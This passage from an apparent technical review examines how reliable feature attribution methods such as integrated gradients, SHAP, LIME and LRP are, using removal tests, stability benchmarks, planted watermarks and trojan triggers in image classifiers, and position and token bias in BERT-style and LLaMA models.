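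Their correction, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its output. If $z$ holds the model's scores for the classes, the corrected scores are $Wz+b$. For example, if blanking half of a scan always adds 2 to the score for "healthy", subtracting 2 corrects it. MCal fits $W$ and $b$ on pairs of clean and blanked inputs, training the corrected scores for the blanked input to match the class that the model predicted for the clean one. With four classes, this means fitting only 20 numbers, and the problem is convex, so the training can't get stuck in a poor local solution. Because the bias depends on how much of the input is missing, Sridhar and colleagues recommend fitting a separate correction for each share of blanked features.

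They tested eight medical datasets. Without a correction, the bias was between 0.10 and 0.19. The table gives the figures for four of them.

| Data | Uncorrected | Other replacement | Retrained on blanked inputs | Built-in handling of missing inputs | MCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 0.118 | 0.151 | 0.0007 | 0.140 | 0.007 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.170 | 0.097 | 0.027 | 0.150 | 0.009 |
| Medical exam questions | 0.161 | 0.150 | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.0009 |
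| Breast cancer measurements | 0.102 | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.213 | 0.00002 |

MCal did better than retraining on seven of the eight datasets. The comparison somewhat favours MCal, because it used a separate correction for each share of missing features, while a single retrained model covered all of them. When MCal used a single correction for all shares, it usually did worse than retraining.

The results for built-in handling conflict with earlier work. Vision transformers divide an image into patches, and *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* found that leaving patches out reduced the bias substantially. Sridhar and colleagues modified a transformer in a similar way, but the bias fell only slightly for chest X-rays and rose for brain scans. The two teams used different data, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

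A low score on this measure can also hide changes in individual predictions, because it compares only the overall shares of each class. If blanking regions switched ten predictions from "tumour" to "healthy" and ten the other way, the score would be zero. Sometimes the prediction should change. If the blanked region contained the tumour, "healthy" is a reasonable answer for what remains, but MCal trains on "tumour" as the right answer. It may therefore remove some of the effect that an attribution is supposed to measure.

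Sridhar and colleagues report that LIME and SHAP explanations of a model's predictions on brain scans improved after calibration with MCal. Their evidence comes from a removal test that kept only the top-ranked patches and measured how much confidence the model lost. MCal was fitted to preserve the original prediction on blanked inputs, so the loss could shrink even if the ranking of the patches had not improved. The explanations also describe the model combined with MCal, which matters to anyone auditing the original model.

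A related 2025 method, ReCalX, recalibrates the model's probabilities for the same kind of altered input. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration*, which introduces the method, proves that unreliable probabilities on altered inputs directly reduce explanation quality.

### When the test shares the method's bias

A removal test has to replace pixels with some value, and that choice can repeat the error the test is supposed to detect. The edge detector from the discussion of baselines, $f(x_1,x_2)=x_2(1-x_1)$, shows this when $x_1$ is a black pixel and $x_2$ is a white one. Integrated gradients with a black baseline gives the black pixel a score of zero. A removal test that paints pixels black doesn't change that pixel, so the output stays the same and the test confirms the score. With a white baseline and white paint, the white pixel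 gets the zero score and the test confirms that too, so neither test can reveal that the network needs both pixels.

Tomsett and colleagues found a shared bias in practice. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, and applied removal tests to four attribution methods on all 10,000 test images. They added an edge detector, which should have ranked last because it ignores the network.

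The edge detector did badly when the highest-ranked pixels were removed first, as it should. When the lowest-ranked pixels were removed first, it and deep Taylor decomposition were among the best methods. Edge-like maps give low ranks to large areas of uniform colour, and replacing these with the average colour removes little that helps the network recognise the object. Any map that looks like an outline therefore scores well on this second test, whether or not it has anything to do with the network.

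Methods with negative scores had the opposite problem. SHAP and gradient times input can mark pixels as evidence against the predicted class by giving them negative scores, and a test that removes the lowest-scoring pixels first starts with these. Both methods did worse than removing pixels in random order. They did better than random on the 1,600 images where the network was less confident, so the poor result partly reflects the network's confidence.

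The colour used to replace removed pixels mattered too. When the highest-ranked pixels were removed first, gradient times input did best with the average colour, and SHAP did best with a random colour. For a given method, results from these two versions of the test had a correlation across images of 0.57 to 0.77. A different test changes one pixel at a time and correlates the effect on the output with the pixel's score. Its results had a correlation of only 0.00 to 0.34 with those of the test that removes the highest-ranked pixels first.

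The tests also did not rank the methods consistently from one image to the next. Tomsett and colleagues measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and without the edge detector it was 0.37. An average over 10,000 images can therefore look precise but still be a poor guide to which map to trust for a given image.

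These figures come from one network and one dataset. Tomsett and colleagues use them to illustrate that such tests can fail, not to estimate how often they fail in general. Because the tests can fail, a single removal score is weak evidence for a method.

### Stable but wrong attributions

Stability is easier to measure than accuracy, because it only requires altering an image slightly and checking whether the attribution stays the same. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar did this for four methods, four networks and about 70,000 images in their benchmark, *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (April 2026). They rotated each image by 15 degrees, shifted it by 20 pixels, brightened it, added noise or compressed it. They kept a pair of original and altered images only if the network predicted the same class for both, since an explanation can reasonably change when the prediction does.

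The table gives their results for ImageNet. The overlap is the number of entries in the top 100 of both maps divided by the number in the top 100 of at least one.

| Method | SSIM | Rank correlation, as reported | Rank correlation, usual scale | Overlap of top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
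| LIME | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar rescale rank correlations so that 0.5 means no relation, and their overall scores are consistent with the reported column only if it uses that scale. On the usual scale, the correlation for integrated gradients is 0.21, which means that most of the order of the scores was lost, although they describe it as preserved.

Other figures in the benchmark call for caution. The authors report that 63% of the ImageNet pairs kept their prediction, but the highest rates they give for the five alterations average only 41%. The finding that Grad-CAM is the most stable is probably sound, since it held for all 12 combinations of dataset and network.

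Grad-CAM's stability doesn't show that it is the most accurate method. In the convolutional networks, its map is a grid of about 7 by 7 cells enlarged to 224 by 224 pixels. Each cell is 32 pixels wide, so a shift of 20 pixels moves the picture by less than one cell. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that the coarse grid absorbs small changes. A method that highlighted the centre of every image, whatever the network, would get a perfect score on all three measures, so perfect stability doesn't limit how biased a method can be.

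The benchmark's results on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, come close to showing this. The researchers gave each network a new output layer with 80 classes and did no training on the dataset, so the predictions were presumably close to arbitrary. Grad-CAM still had an overall stability score of 0.67, compared with 0.72 on ImageNet.

A correct attribution can also look unstable. If an image rotates by 15 degrees, an accurate map should rotate with it. The benchmark compares the two maps pixel by pixel without rotating the second one back, so it penalises a map for rotating with the image.

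## Images with watermarks and other planted features

Planting marks in images gives researchers a known answer to check attributions against, which stability and removal tests lack. Much of this work responds to a well-known case in which researchers found a mark that nobody had planted.

### The tag on the horse pictures

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two image classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs: a neural network and an older type of model based on Fisher vectors, which summarise the small patterns in an image as a long list of numbers. Both recognised horses accurately. For a picture of a horse, the network's LRP map highlighted the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector model's map highlighted the lower left corner, where a line of text named the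 picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, which distinguished them from other pictures.

The researchers then cut the tag out of the pictures, which significantly weakened the Fisher vector model's prediction of "horse" but left the network's virtually unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's prediction from "car" to "horse".

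Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but had learned to follow his questioners' facial expressions. He couldn't answer when he couldn't see a face.

The edited pictures show that the model relied on the tag, but not that LRP highlighted the tag for that reason. Text has sharp edges, so a map might highlight it regardless of what the model had learned, in which case the discovery was partly luck. The neural network's map is evidence against this, because it highlighted the horse and not the tag. But the two models also differ in many other ways, which could explain why their maps differ.

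### A watermark on cats and dogs

In 2026, Clark and colleagues ran a controlled experiment with 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128 by 128 pixels. They made three versions of the data. In the first, a light, translucent watermark containing a logo and some text partly covered 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so its presence helped predict the class. In the second, the watermark appeared on half the pictures of each animal, so it carried no information about the class. The third had no watermarks. For each version, they trained a small convolutional network from five random starting points on each of five splits of the data.

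The table shows how well the networks distinguished dogs from cats. AUROC is the same measure as the AUC in the simulations, applied here to ranking dogs above cats.

| Watermark in training | Tested with informative watermark | Tested with uninformative watermark | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Uninformative | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| None | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

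The networks trained with the informative watermark clearly relied on it, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was instead on a random half of the pictures. They did better with no watermarks, probably because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Random watermarks push some cats' scores above some dogs', whereas removing the watermark from every picture affects cats and dogs alike.

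To measure how strongly a map highlights the watermark, Clark and colleagues compare the average importance of a pixel in the watermarked area with that of a pixel in the whole image:

$$\mathrm{RIW}=\frac{\frac{1}{D_w}\sum_{i\in W}a_i}{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}a_i}.$$

Here $a_i$ is the absolute attribution of pixel $i$ averaged over the three colour channels, $W$ is the set of $D_w=1{,}983$ pixels under the watermark, and $D=16{,}384$ is the number of pixels in the image. A value of 1 means the watermarked area is no more important than the rest. A value of 2 means the watermark, with 12% of the pixels, gets 24% of the total importance. If a map highlighted only the watermark, the value would be 8.3.

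They tested integrated gradients, deconvolution (DeconvNet), Gradient SHAP, which approximates SHAP with gradients, and two versions of LRP. LRP-ε is close to the basic version, and LRP-αβ gives more weight to positive contributions. For comparison, they added an edge filter and the raw pixel values, neither of which uses a network. The averages below are for cat pictures. The first three columns are for pictures with the watermark, and the last is for the same pictures without it.

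| Method | Informative in training | Uninformative in training | Absent in training | Informative in training, picture without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 | 1.06 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 | 1.11 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 | 1.10 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 | 1.17 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 | 1.01 |
| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.07 |
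| Raw pixel values | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 0.97 |

Every method highlighted the watermark for every network. The networks trained without watermarks had the highest scores, so an auditor comparing these maps to find the shortcut would have suspected the wrong networks. Because the watermark was always in the same place, its absence was as informative as its presence, yet the maps gave the area where it would have been little more than average importance (last column). The results were similar when the watermark appeared in random places.

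Clark and colleagues then calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation in RIW that a factor explains. The presence of a watermark explained between 45% and 67%, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative in training explained only 2% or 3%. They conclude that the maps mainly reflect salience (how much a structure stands out in the picture) rather than what the network has learned.

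The figure of 2% or 3% understates the effect of training because it pools pictures with and without the watermark, and most of the variation comes from the difference between those two groups. For watermarked cat pictures alone, the published means and standard errors imply that training explains about 11% of the variation for integrated gradients and 19% for LRP-αβ. That is still too little to tell from one picture whether a network uses the shortcut. When the comparison includes the networks trained without watermarks, training explains between 8% and 31% even by the original calculation, so the maps depend on the network to some extent.

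### Colour encoding and lightness

Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that 0 stood for the brightest pixels and 1 for the darkest. The pictures did not change, and the new networks were about as accurate as the old ones. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now lowered the importance of the area it covered, even for networks that relied on the watermark. The same happened with integrated gradients for networks that had seen watermarks in training. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark more importance.

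This is largely the baseline problem again, because Gradient SHAP, LRP-ε and integrated gradients all measure from zero, which represents white once the colours are inverted. For these three methods, much of the watermark's high score in the main experiment therefore came from the convention that bright pixels have large values. Clark and colleagues also infer that raw pixel values affect most of the methods more than sharp edges do.

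Their second study changed the lightness of whole images instead of adding a watermark. They took 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, separated each into hue, lightness and saturation, and made two versions of the data. In the first, they darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. In the second, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter, so lightness did not indicate the class. Networks trained on the first version had an AUROC of 0.97 on similar data but only 0.64 on the second version, a larger drop than with the watermark.

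Every method except deconvolution gave the lightness channel more importance in brightened pictures and less in darkened ones, regardless of what the network had learned. Maps that reflected the shortcut should have given the channel more importance in both cases, because darkness indicated an animal as strongly as brightness indicated a vehicle. Deconvolution showed this pattern, and only for the networks trained with the shortcut. This doesn't contradict Nie and colleagues' proof about deconvolution, which concerns random networks and the shapes in a map rather than its channels.

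### Whether the high scores are errors

As with suppressors, a high score for an uninformative watermark overstates its association with the target but may accurately measure how much the network uses it. Networks trained without watermarks had a lower AUROC when watermarks appeared (0.87 or 0.85 instead of 0.90), so the watermark affected their outputs. Networks trained with the uninformative watermark may also have used it as a suppressor, to remove its effect from the pixels underneath. Clark and colleagues did not measure how much adding the watermark changed each network's output, so their data can't show how much of the high score reflects use.

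They also discarded the signs of the attributions. The watermark should count as evidence for "dog" in a network that relies on the shortcut, but there is no reason to expect it to favour either class in other networks. In the randomisation tests, some differences between networks were visible in signed scores but not in absolute scores, and the same could have been true here.

People looking for shortcuts usually conclude from a highlighted watermark that the network has learned to associate it with a class. Neither point justifies that conclusion, which would have been wrong for two of the three groups of networks in this experiment.

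Clark and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They controlled the watermark but not the rest of the picture, so the cats and dogs may sometimes have received at least as much importance as the watermark. They tested one standard type of convolutional network and left the attribution methods at their default settings. They accept that the information a feature carries and its novelty can also affect the scores, although they consider salience the main factor.

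### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In the horse example, anyone who sees the tag highlighted can guess what is wrong. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ask whether maps help people who don't know what to look for. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and planted three shortcuts in them: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. In the hand X-rays, the tag marked children who had not reached puberty.

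Before testing any map, they checked what each network had learned. For a shortcut $c$ tied to class $j$, they calculated

$$P\big(\text{the prediction for } x \text{ with } c \text{ added is } j \,\big|\, \text{the prediction for } x \text{ is not } j\big).$$

A network counted as relying on the tag if adding the tag changed the prediction to "pre-puberty" in more than 85% of such pictures, and as normal if this figure was below 10% for every shortcut and class. This check directly measures whether the network uses the shortcut, without needing an attribution method.

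They then used SSIM, the measure of visual similarity from the randomisation tests, to make four comparisons:

- Known shortcut: the map of a shortcut network for a marked picture, compared with an ideal map that highlights only the mark. A high value is good.
- Ordinary pictures: the maps of a shortcut network and a normal network for an unmarked picture. A high value means that the map gives no warning.
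- False alarm: the maps of the same two networks for a marked picture. A high value means that the map can't show which network uses the mark.
- False alarm against the ideal: the map of a normal network for a marked picture, compared with the ideal map for a shortcut network. A high value is bad.

These are the results for the hand X-rays.

| Shortcut and comparison | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
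|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known shortcut | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, ordinary pictures | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag, false alarm against the ideal | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur, known shortcut | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, ordinary pictures | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

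The maps highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it. For the plain gradient on the dog pictures, a normal network's map matched the ideal shortcut map slightly better than the shortcut network's own map did (0.76 against 0.71). This agrees with the watermark experiment, and in this one the researchers had confirmed that adding the mark rarely changed the normal networks' predictions to the class in question.

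The maps did much worse with the blurred background. This result calls for some caution, because another table in the appendix seems to report the same comparison for blur with values between 0.49 and 0.92, and the difference is not explained. But Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Yilun Zhou and colleagues that also found attribution methods ineffective for shortcuts that are hard to see.

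The evidence about ordinary pictures is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no warning of an unknown shortcut, but for three of the four methods, the similarity between the two networks' maps was below 0.4, which they class as weak, so the maps did differ. The paper doesn't report how similar the maps of two normal networks would be, so these figures can't show whether the shortcut caused the difference.

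A study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, avoids this problem by asking people to judge the networks. Participants rated, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely), whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, and others saw only the predictions. A third group saw results from TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept the user chooses, and a fourth saw a list of the training pictures with the most influence on a prediction. The researchers told only some participants that the model might use a shortcut. The table gives the median ratings.

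| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Shortcut model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues stress that people who had no warning never clearly rejected the shortcut model, and that people with a warning rejected it only when they used TCAV. Still, SmoothGrad made people without a warning more cautious. They gave the shortcut model a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for people who saw only predictions, and the paper marks this result as statistically significant. A rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, so a typical participant had doubts about the model but did not reject it.

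Based on these results, they recommend confirming a visible shortcut by computing maps for pictures that contain it and for the class it goes with. But the user must already suspect the shortcut to choose those pictures and that class.

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) object that the similarity measures are hard to interpret. In an artificial example, maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the comparison with the ideal map, and perfect maps scored 1. They propose instead training a second model to predict from a map whether the network it explains uses a shortcut. For each shortcut, they trained 100 networks with it and 100 without it on simple drawn shapes. They then trained the second model on maps from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on maps from the remaining 30 of each.

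The second model was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise spread over the picture, compared with 50% for guessing. It was also right 84% to 90% of the time on unmarked pictures from the class that the shortcut pointed to. The maps therefore contain information about a shortcut even when the shortcut isn't in the picture, often in a form that people can't see. However, an auditor couldn't use this method to find an unknown shortcut, because the second model learned from 140 networks whose use of that same shortcut was already known.

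The result is compatible with the weak effect that Clark and colleagues found. They reduced each map to one number, whereas this second model used the whole map and compared shortcut networks with networks trained on clean pictures. In the watermark experiment, too, maps differed more between these two kinds of network than between networks trained with informative and uninformative watermarks.

Lapuschkin and colleagues developed a procedure called SpRAy, which computes LRP maps for all the pictures in a class and groups similar maps together. For aeroplanes, it separated out a group in which their neural network relied on the borders of the picture, a problem the researchers had missed when they looked through maps for all 20 classes by hand. Software had padded the photographs to make them square, and for aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue. Changing the padding strongly affected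 the network's output.

This is the best evidence here that attributions can reveal an unsuspected shortcut. It also counts against explaining the maps purely by salience, since a map that only traced edges would have missed plain borders. But it is a single case, and a person still has to decide which groups of maps indicate a fault.

### Planted faults in larger networks

*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested attributions on larger networks with deliberate faults known as trojans. Such a network classifies most pictures normally but gives a particular wrong answer when a trigger appears, such as "bullfrog" for any picture with a smiley-face sticker. The attribution test used stickers as triggers, and they produced the intended wrong answer between 92% and 98% of the time.

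They applied 16 attribution methods from a popular software library to two networks, ResNet-50 and VGG-19, using 100 pictures with stickers. For each resulting attribution map, they calculated the correlation between its pixel scores and a correct map that was 1 on the sticker and 0 elsewhere. They compared the results with those of an edge detector.

Only occlusion, which covers one part of the image at a time and records how the output changes, consistently beat the edge detector. The plain gradient, LIME, an approximation of Shapley values and two other methods that alter the input beat it only slightly on average. Integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and LRP were among the methods that did not beat it on average.

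The correlation is a strict measure. The stickers covered about 8% of the picture, so a map that highlighted a quarter of the sticker and nothing else would have a correlation of only 0.48 with the correct map, although a person would see at once where the problem was. Maps with low scores might therefore still help someone looking for the fault. But the scores do show that most of the methods were little better at locating the sticker than a filter that ignores the network.

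Occlusion probably did best because it directly tests whether a region affects the output. Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed their finding similarly, by cutting the tag out of the horse pictures. But Casper and colleagues note that occlusion has trouble with very small features, very large ones and features that work in combination. Covering part of a picture also creates the kind of unfamiliar input that causes missingness bias.

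The test was easier in one respect because it supplied pictures that contained the trigger. An attribution map can only describe features of the picture it is given, so it cannot reveal a trigger that appears in none of the available pictures. Casper and colleagues therefore also tested tools that generate pictures designed to make the model give a chosen answer. People used these pictures to try to identify the trigger from eight options, and no single tool brought their average success rate above 50%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

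### From planted marks to real shortcuts

Networks learn planted associations unusually strongly, so Casper and colleagues expect their triggers to be easier to find than real faults. If so, failure on planted marks is stronger evidence against using a method on real ones than success is in its favor. The same reasoning applies to the networks that Adebayo and colleagues tested, which followed the shortcut in more than 85% of cases. It applies less well to the watermark experiment, where the networks relied partly on the watermark and partly on the animals themselves. A real shortcut that dominates a model's decisions, as the tag did in the Fisher vector model, might produce a clearer difference between maps than the watermark did.

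A planted feature's visibility matters at least as much as its strength. The watermark, the hospital tag and the stickers all stand out, and the maps tended to highlight the watermark and the tag even for networks that did not rely on them. Real shortcuts can be just as conspicuous, or as faint as a difference in blur or image quality. If the main results for blur are right, the maps make the opposite error there and miss a feature that the network relies on, so an experiment with only bright marks would show the false alarms but not the misses.

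Clark and colleagues point out that brain lesions and cancer cells often stand out from the surrounding tissue, so an attribution map may highlight them, and appear to succeed, even if the network has learned nothing about them. They call for tests in which the informative feature blends into its background. A simpler safeguard is to compare the map with one from a similar network trained on data in which the suspected feature carries no information.

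Clark and colleagues used a network with three convolutional layers, but false alarms or weak performance also appeared in the other two comparisons, which included the 50-layer ResNet-50. Small size alone is therefore not a convincing reason to dismiss the results. A more serious limitation is that all three teams tested convolutional networks. A vision transformer can combine information from distant patches in its first layer, so its gradients need not follow edges in the same way. Applying the percentages from these experiments to vision transformers would require a new test.

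## Experiments on text and language models

In the watermark experiments, pixels got high scores partly because they stood out from the picture. In text, a token (a word, part of a word or punctuation mark) may get a high score because of its position or because of which token it is. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025) tested for both biases in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, using texts that contain nothing to learn.

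### Random tokens with random labels

Kamp and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and its 2024 successor ModernBERT, as classifiers on three datasets, using ten random seeds for each model on each dataset. Each dataset had 8,000 texts for training and 1,000 for testing. Each text had 20 randomly ordered tokens and one of two labels, chosen at random. One dataset mixed the words "table" and "the" with full stops, and another mixed full stops with commas. In the third, every text was a different ordering of the same punctuation marks. As expected, the classifiers did no better than chance.

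For every test text, the researchers recorded which token got the highest score from each of six methods: LIME, a version of SHAP, plain gradients, integrated gradients, and the two gradient methods multiplied by the input. Without bias, each position should get the highest score 5% of the time, and full stops should get it as often as commas.

They measured departures from this with the Jensen-Shannon distance between two distributions $P$ and $Q$,

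$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)},\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the measure used for missingness bias, here with logarithms to base 2. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. A 60:40 split between full stops and commas is 0.09 away from an even one. The study uses the distance in three ways:

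- Bias-agg pools the winning tokens from all ten seeds and measures how far their distribution is from uniform.
- Bias-cons is the average distance between the distributions for two seeds.
- Bias-attr is the average distance between one method's pooled distribution and those of the other five.

The table gives Bias-agg, with BERT before the slash and ModernBERT after it.

| Method | Position, words | Position, stops and commas | Position, punctuation | Token, words | Token, stops and commas | Token, punctuation |
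|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.19 / 0.22 | 0.26 / 0.26 | 0.23 / 0.10 | 0.09 / 0.03 | 0.02 / 0.05 | 0.19 / 0.22 |
| LIME | 0.15 / 0.12 | 0.23 / 0.07 | 0.24 / 0.03 | 0.03 / 0.05 | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.20 / 0.23 |
| Plain gradient | 0.39 / 0.24 | 0.53 / 0.66 | 0.44 / 0.05 | 0.04 / 0.30 | 0.06 / 0.01 | 0.34 / 0.56 |
| Gradient times input | 0.18 / 0.11 | 0.37 / 0.36 | 0.30 / 0.05 | 0.02 / 0.16 | 0.06 / 0.04 | 0.16 / 0.34 |
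| Integrated gradients | 0.15 / 0.07 | 0.11 / 0.16 | 0.23 / 0.04 | 0.03 / 0.14 | 0.02 / 0.10 | 0.07 / 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients times input | 0.17 / 0.11 | 0.31 / 0.34 | 0.31 / 0.09 | 0.12 / 0.21 | 0.04 / 0.11 | 0.19 / 0.21 |

The largest bias was in ModernBERT on full stops and commas, where the plain gradient favoured the start of the text. The distance of 0.66 is equivalent to the first token ranking highest about three-quarters of the time, with the other 19 positions sharing the rest equally. In the same classifiers, integrated gradients was more even across positions but favoured full stops over commas. Its distance of 0.10 corresponds to a split of about 62:38.

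BERT had less token bias than ModernBERT in 15 of 18 comparisons, and ModernBERT had less position bias in 13. On full stops and commas, their average position bias was the same. Kamp and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between the two biases, but that conclusion is tentative because they compared only two models. Part of the pattern also follows from recording a single winner per text. Because the text is random, the winning token is random if the first position always wins, and the winning position is random if a particular punctuation mark always wins. The plain gradient in ModernBERT comes close to each of these extremes on a different dataset, with a position bias of 0.66 and a token bias of 0.01 on one, and 0.05 and 0.56 on the other.

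### Method, model or seed

In experiments by Kamp and colleagues, position bias varied with both the method and the model. On full stops and commas in ModernBERT, it was 0.66 for plain gradients and 0.07 for LIME. On the punctuation data, the plain gradient's position bias was 0.44 in BERT and 0.05 in ModernBERT. These results fit the paper's opening argument, that the bias can come from the method, the model and the seed together, better than its conclusion that the bias is expected to stem from the method.

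Ten simulated classifiers with random winning positions served as a baseline for chance. For every model, method and dataset, the real seeds differed from each other more than the simulated ones did. So the seed matters, but the test can't detect a bias that all seeds share, because the distance between identical distributions is zero however skewed they are.

Bias-agg is closer to attribution bias as defined here, since pooling cancels preferences that vary from seed to seed, although ten seeds don't cancel them completely. For position, the average distance between two seeds was 0.21 to 0.26. By a rough calculation, random differences of that size would leave a Bias-agg of about 0.05. The plain gradient's large position biases are far above this, but several of the small values in the table are not.

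The scores may still describe the classifiers correctly. A network trained on random labels still computes some function of the text, and its output may depend most on the first token. Because the controlled data rule out a link between position and label, a high score for the first position is biased as a measure of how strongly that position is associated with the label or needed to predict it, but could be correct as a measure of how much the classifier uses it. Replacing the token at each position in turn and measuring how much the output changes would test this.

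Kamp and colleagues ran two removal tests on the punctuation data, and all methods scored close to zero. They conclude that such tests can't detect these biases when a model has failed to learn its task. The scores are close to zero because the tests average the change in the probability of the correct label, and with random labels, increases and decreases cancel out even if each one is large.

They also found that the method that differed most from the others usually had the largest bias, in six of six cases for position and four of six for tokens. When most methods are nearly uniform, a method far from uniform is necessarily far from the others too, so this result is limited evidence that disagreement is a warning sign of bias.

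### Sentences about causes

The second experiment used real text on climate change, Russian politics and traffic congestion. Each input joined three sentences that all described a causal relation ("travel times increase, so...") or three that didn't, and the classifier had to tell which. Every set of three appeared in all six orders. If one sentence gives the strongest signal, it appears twice in each position, so without bias the top-scoring token should fall in each position a third of the time. BERT and ModernBERT both achieved F1 scores above 0.98 on this task.

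The biases were much smaller than on random tokens. In BERT, the methods slightly favoured the last sentence, especially in texts without causal relations. ModernBERT's Bias-agg was only 0.01 to 0.03 on those texts, but ranged from 0.01 for LIME to 0.11 for SHAP on texts with causal relations. A Bias-agg of 0.11 arises, for example, if one position wins 46% of the time.

Again, BERT may actually rely more on the last sentence. Any of the three sentences is enough to determine the label, so training doesn't penalise a classifier that mostly uses the last one. The experiment also didn't measure word bias, because natural text has no uniform distribution of words to compare with. LIME's winning words in BERT were mostly causal verbs such as "produce" and "weaken", though, while those of integrated gradients in ModernBERT also included punctuation, articles and topic words such as "climate".

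### Baselines for text generators

Integrated gradients is harder to justify for models that generate text. A language model turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers, and the usual baseline sets every embedding to zero. The method moves from this baseline to the real text by multiplying the embeddings by a factor $\alpha$ that grows from 0 to 1. A token's embedding multiplied by 0.5 doesn't represent any token, so the model never saw the points in between during training.

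Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, looked at the gradients along the path in LLaMA-3.2 and found that at $\alpha=0.01$ they were large and concentrated on the first few tokens. They attribute this to attention sinks, early tokens that receive a lot of attention in these models regardless of meaning. The large gradients near zero dominate the integral. Such models also rescale their internal values to a standard size, which probably contributes to the large gradients. If a function depends only on the direction of its input, its derivative at $\alpha x$ is $1/\alpha$ times its derivative at $x$, or 100 times as large at $\alpha=0.01$.

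In one example, the model predicted that a person was "liberal". The plain gradient highlighted the word "Columbia", while integrated gradients gave much of the credit to the opening tokens. The second result looks wrong, but nobody knows the correct attribution. Liu and colleagues provide broader evidence from a removal test on six models, using 1,000 story passages and 1,000 German-English translations. They replaced the 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens that each method ranked highest and recorded how far the log-probability of the right next word fell. A larger fall indicates a better attribution. They compared integrated gradients with the size of the plain gradient and with their own method, Fisher Scope, which measures a token's effect on the whole distribution of next words and needs no baseline.

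| Model and text | Tokens replaced by | Integrated gradients | Plain gradient | Fisher Scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 3B, stories | zeros | 0.69 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| | padding | 0.77 | 1.35 | 1.37 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, translation | zeros | 1.12 | 1.01 | 1.15 |
| | padding | 1.80 | 1.58 | 1.85 |
| Gemma-3 1B, stories | zeros | 0.69 | 1.64 | 1.67 |
| | padding | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-3 4B, translation | zeros | 1.34 | 1.06 | 1.20 |
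| | padding | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

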